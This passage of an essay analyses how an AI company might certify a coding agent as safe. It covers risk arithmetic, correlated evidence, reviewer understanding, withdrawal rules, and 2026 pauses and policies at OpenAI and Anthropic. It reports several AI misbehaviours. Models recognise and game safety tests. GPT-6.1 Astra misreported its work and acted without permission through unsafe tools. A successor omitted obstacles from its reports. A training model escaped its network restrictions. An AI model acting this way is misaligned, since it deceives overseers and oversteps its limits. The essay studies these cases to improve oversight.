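total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the risk of some disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 5%. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a million to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000. The total is about 500 times the claimed risk. As in the conservative Bayesian examples, claiming an even lower risk would barely reduce the total.

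Suppose the coding agent's risk is 5% per year if the argument is flawed. The total risk stays below 1 in 1,000 only if the chance of a flaw is below 1.8%. Even if the argument's conclusion were that the agent could never break in, the company could tolerate only a 2% chance of a flaw. The company would do better to limit the damage a flaw could do. If an extra barrier that played no part in the argument cut the 5% to 1%, the company could tolerate a 9% chance of a flaw.

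Outsiders found large gaps in DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a researcher, so 1.8% looks optimistic.

In this formula, the risk if the argument is flawed should be whatever a sensible person would believe about the system without the argument. Otherwise the formula can make anything look dangerous. A critic could suppose that a kettle's safety case has a 1% chance of a flaw, and that the kettle has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if so. That 5% is absurd, because people would know that kettles were fairly safe even without a safety case. For a general AI, people disagree enormously about this number, and a hopeful executive can make the risk look negligible by choosing a tiny one. Someone with no stake in the release should choose the number, before anyone knows what the finished case will claim.

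### Confidence in a whole case

A safety case has many parts, and a flaw in one may be enough to invalidate it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a small piece of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the researchers needed about 99.3% confidence in each part. Two calculations give this result. If the doubts are independent, multiplying the confidence in each part gives 0.993⁷, or about 95%. Adding up the doubts gives 7 × 0.7%, or about 5%, and the total doubt can't be higher than that even if the doubts are related.

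The coding company needs more than 95% confidence, since it can tolerate only a 1.8% chance of a flaw. If the case has seven parts, the company needs about 99.7% confidence in each. A full safety case might have 70 parts. If the doubts about them were independent, 99.3% confidence in each would give about 61% confidence in the whole.

The researchers thought it would be very hard to reach such confidence in judgements about the future. They noted that a different structure might help, such as several separate arguments for the same claim. If two arguments fail independently, each with a 10% chance, the chance that both fail is 1%.

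The confidence assigned to each part needs a justification. The researchers give the example of a weather forecaster who has been right 19 times out of 20, which justifies 95% confidence in the next forecast. No one who writes AI safety cases has a record like that, so the researchers tried using language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. They argue that this makes the estimates easier to reproduce and could make the reasoning behind them easier to inspect. But a panel of language models can reproduce the same mistake every time, particularly if the models learned from much the same text.

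In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who work on safety at NASA, made a broader criticism of the methods that researchers had proposed for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They found that the inventors of these methods had usually presented one example with a plausible result, and had rarely run an experiment or checked the method against past systems. They also showed that the methods could give implausible results. If a method averaged the confidence in 100 items of evidence, it could give 99% confidence in a car with 99 excellent parts and no brakes.

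The researchers who studied the cyberattack case also found numbers hard to justify, though they thought trying to estimate them had improved the safety case. I think rough numbers are more useful for refusing a certificate than for granting one. If even optimistic guesses leave the total risk above the limit, the company has a good reason to refuse, but it learns very little from optimistic guesses that put the risk below the limit.

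### Evidence that fails together

The executive may take comfort from several kinds of evidence that agree. Suppose the executive initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is unsafe, and the company runs five kinds of test. A safe agent always passes, while an unsafe one passes each kind a third of the time. If the results are independent, an unsafe agent has a 1 in 243 chance of passing all five, so five passes lower the executive's estimate from 20% to about 0.1%.

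Now suppose that 30% of unsafe agents recognise every kind of test and always pass, while the others pass each kind about 5% of the time. About a third of unsafe agents still pass any single test, so each test looks as good as before. But 30% of them now pass all five. Five passes therefore cut the risk only to 7.0%, compared with 7.7% after one pass.

Real evidence can share a weakness even when the methods look quite different. OpenAI uses both fixed tests and simulations built from real conversations, and acknowledges that a model may recognise either as a test. Good results on both are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the methods had different weaknesses. The company can check for this by writing next to each item of evidence what an unsafe agent would need in order to pass. Items with the same answer should count as little more than one item. A proof about the barrier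 would have a different answer from the tests, because recognising a test doesn't help an agent get through a barrier.

### Whether the person signing understands the case

An executive can sign a safety case without understanding any of this. A good safety case used to be fairly strong evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. It is weaker evidence now that a language model can write a coherent one in minutes and companies are under pressure to release quickly.

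In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that decision-makers should have to demonstrate their understanding. The group includes two of the people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case. The decision-maker would write a short statement claiming to understand four things well enough to decide: the system in its setting, the argument that it is safe, the decision itself, and why the company has framed the decision that way. The decision-maker would have to be able to explain each one, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it, and revise it when something changes.

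The company must also identify the simplifications it relies on and argue that each is true enough for the decision. Barrett and colleagues call these "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. For the coding agent, one such simplification would be that sessions are independent. This is false, because customers copy each other's instructions, but the executive may be able to show that it doesn't matter much. Finally, the decision-maker lists what they don't understand and states whether each item matters. They can rely on experts for some of these items if they have good grounds to.

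For example, before showing the coding company's executive the engineers' answer, an examiner could ask how the total risk would change if the log reader missed half of all attempts. An executive who had only memorised the summary would probably get this wrong. Questions that ask for a prediction work especially well because bluffing is hard when someone can check the answer.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios, playing the roles themselves. In one, a fictional robotics company was deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work near people. The other was the argument of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The researchers report that they could apply the method to both, and that doing so led them to change the system, the safety argument and the decision. They also wrote tests of a decision-maker's understanding,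 but nobody took them. So there is no evidence yet that people who don't understand a safety case would fail the tests, or that those who pass make better decisions.

I still think the list of things not understood is worth adopting now, since it takes little effort and gives a reviewer somewhere to start. Barrett and colleagues add that it may be useful just to know that we can't understand a very advanced AI. If the executive can't say what would make the agent dangerous, or name anyone who can, that is a reason to refuse certification.

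### Four possible decisions

The company can reach one of four decisions about the agent.

| Decision | When the company should take it |
|---|---|
| Certify | The agent has met none of the refusal conditions, the team has answered or openly accepted every defeater, and the total risk is below 1 in 1,000 per year, counting the chance of a flaw in the argument |
| Certify a narrower use | The evidence supports the claim for only some customers, tools or tasks, and the company can block the rest |
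| Refuse | The agent meets a refusal condition, or the company can't show that the total risk is below the limit |
| Withdraw | After certification, something changes or comes to light that would have led the company to refuse |

Certifying a narrower use is often sensible, but it also gives a hopeful team another way to rescue a bad result. Suppose all three attempted break-ins had happened on networks shared by several businesses. The company could exclude shared networks and claim a perfect record on the rest. But it would have chosen the boundary after seeing where the failures were, and the same fault might show up elsewhere in another 2,000 sessions. It should run new tests of the narrower use before certifying it.

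Refusal includes cases where the company simply doesn't know, and it doesn't stop the company from releasing the agent without a certificate.

### When a certificate should end

The company can withdraw a certificate at any time. Even if nobody has found a problem, the certificate expires after six months unless the company shows again that the agent is safe. Certificates expire partly because, as OpenAI writes, evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A new generation may recognise tests that the last one didn't.

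Some events should end a certificate before it expires. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. The coding company should likewise withdraw its certificate if it retrains the agent, gives the agent a new tool, finds a fault in the log reader, or learns that an assumption behind the barrier's proof has failed or that a customer's agent has tried to break into a computer.

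The burden of proof matters a great deal when an alarm goes off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI adopted for training and testing its stronger models. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff must pause the affected work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule, like OpenAI's cyber threshold for Astra, treats uncertainty as danger.

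Suppose the coding company applied this rule to its million sessions a day, with a monitor that wrongly flagged one session in 10,000. Staff would have to investigate 100 false alarms a day, each within half an hour, and would soon be tempted to dismiss alarms without looking. The company could instead pause individual sessions on weak evidence and reserve withdrawal for a confirmed attempt, or for more unexplained alarms than a limit it had set in advance.

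Stopping a model can be quick once someone has decided to do it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order. At a million sessions a day, about 400 sessions of the coding agent would start in 35 seconds, and more than 40,000 in the hour that the two 30-minute steps allow. The company could therefore prevent far more sessions by deciding faster than by building a faster switch.

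Withdrawal can't undo what the agent has already done. In their robotics example, Barrett and colleagues raise three problems of timing: the delay between noticing a fault and responding, growth in the AI's abilities while the claim is still in force, and code already inside products the company has sold. Any security holes the agent left in customers' programs remain after the coding company switches it off. The company should keep a record of what the agent changed so that it can find and check those programs. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't recall them, so it needs much stronger evidence before publishing them.

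### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company gave safety as the reason. OpenAI's head of safety systems told The Wall Street Journal that the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press ahead with a task without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

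This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. The company had planned the launch, and stopping it gave competitors some advantage. But OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base model, so it didn't lose all the work. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

It is harder to tell what the bar was. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts that nearly two months after the company scrapped 6.1. In the system card thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Dishonest reporting was also one of the two faults in 6.1. GPT-6.2 may report much more honestly than 6.1, and the omissions may be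 minor. But without a published limit on such omissions, outsiders can't tell whether the model met the bar or OpenAI lowered it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also leaves room for this kind of judgment. The company promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A group of senior staff recommends those safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject the advice.

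### Reviews before release

Some dangers arise before anyone decides whether to release a model. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was still in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached the internet. A release certificate would not have covered the model, because nobody was proposing to release it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

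Eight days after the incident, the company published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review would work:

- Someone else on the team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the people responsible for the training run have to reply.
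- The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.
- If someone finds a new problem that may undermine the case, such as a security hole, the company must be ready to pause every related run at once.

Giving each leader a veto makes the procedure stricter than a majority vote would. Suppose each of three leaders would object to half of all bad cases and a tenth of good ones. If they judge independently, at least one will veto 87.5% of the bad cases and 27% of the good ones. A majority vote would stop only 50% of the bad cases and about 3% of the good ones. In practice the leaders' judgments won't be independent, because they read the same documents and work for the same company, so vetoes will stop fewer bad cases than this. The dissenting report helps because it gives them something to read besides the training team's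 argument.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. It also reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set thresholds that would block the model. This is a good condition for refusing a certificate because it covers weak evidence as well as bad behaviour. But if the company measured only what the model wrote, a model could fall below the threshold by no longer mentioning the tests.

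In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the company's approach to the rest of a model's life. It sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. That order makes sense because a model's developers are usually the first people it could harm or deceive. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) cites staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who say some unreleased models are harder to control and may never reach the public. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk, so a company that refuses to release a model still has to decide whether its own staff may use it.

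### Promises to stop

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments in companies' policies to halt development if a model gains dangerous abilities before suitable protections are ready. Companies can easily change these commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company wouldn't pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

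By August, Anthropic argued that its commitment to developing AI safely hadn't changed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company said its safeguards had prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. That may have been true, but arguing that the condition for stopping hadn't arisen doesn't restore a promise to stop if it does. OpenAI's policy also has an exception. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk doesn't increase.

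The record of 2026 suggests that promises are a poor guide to what companies do. OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days in September. Later in the year, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, even though it had dropped its pledge. But if a company stops only by choice, nobody outside can make it stop.

OpenAI has since proposed shared rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each agreed capability limit. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. If these rules applied to every developer, being careful would no longer be a competitive disadvantage.

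The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It also bases them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model that got better at reasoning could therefore become much more dangerous without reaching the limit, unless other tests caught the change. Outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

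### Whether strong safety cases will arrive in time

Ryan Greenblatt predicted in January 2025 that AI companies probably wouldn't manage to write high-assurance safety cases for the systems that most needed them, those that outperform the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Such a case would have to show that a company had perhaps less than a 0.25% chance, over its whole lifetime, of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of producing such a case if they built an AI this capable within four years.

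One reason is security, since the company would have to stop the world's most capable governments from stealing the model. Another is scheming. Greenblatt gave about a 15% chance to an optimistic outcome in which all the evidence from tests and experiments looked good. Even then, he would put the chance of scheming at about 3%. To reach 0.25%, a company would need to cut the risk by another factor of 12, for instance by showing that it could control a scheming AI. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that control couldn't cut the risk by even a factor of 10 without becoming too burdensome for the company.

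Greenblatt also distinguished between being safe and being able to show it. There might be an 80% chance that scheming never becomes a problem, but even if it doesn't, a company could lack the evidence to know that. A certifier who insisted on 0.25% would then have to refuse a safe system, and Greenblatt expected the company to go ahead anyway. He estimated that waiting for a high-assurance case would take many years, longer than any company could wait while its competitors continued. He thought a more responsible company probably shouldn't wait, because it could use its AI to reduce the danger from others.

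The events of 2026 mostly fit this forecast. Greenblatt had observed that few companies had publicly said it might ever be good to slow down. More have now said so, but their pauses have lasted weeks, not years, and OpenAI still describes safety cases as an aspiration. His estimates are personal judgments, and the four years aren't over.

If companies can't show that the risk is below 0.25%, they could aim for a safety case that puts it below 5%. This would be easier to write and could help a company decide which danger to spend its money on. A company that failed to show even 5% would also have alarming evidence to present to a government. Greenblatt accepts that such cases are more feasible but doubts they would change much, because he expects that most companies wouldn't stop if they failed to make one. If so, he thinks an ordinary risk analysis would be about as useful. He would prefer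 tests that could produce clear evidence of danger, and worries that people are building tests whose bad results wouldn't change anyone's actions.

That worry applies equally to high-assurance cases, and a company can partly answer it by announcing in advance what it will do if it can't make the case. For example, it could promise to keep the model off the internet and to publish the failed case within a month. Greenblatt suggests that a company wanting to bind itself should explain its policy publicly and ask its employees to hold it to that policy. With such a commitment, a 5% case would be well worth writing. But nobody would call an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing safe, so the company should publish the result as a risk estimate, not a certificate.
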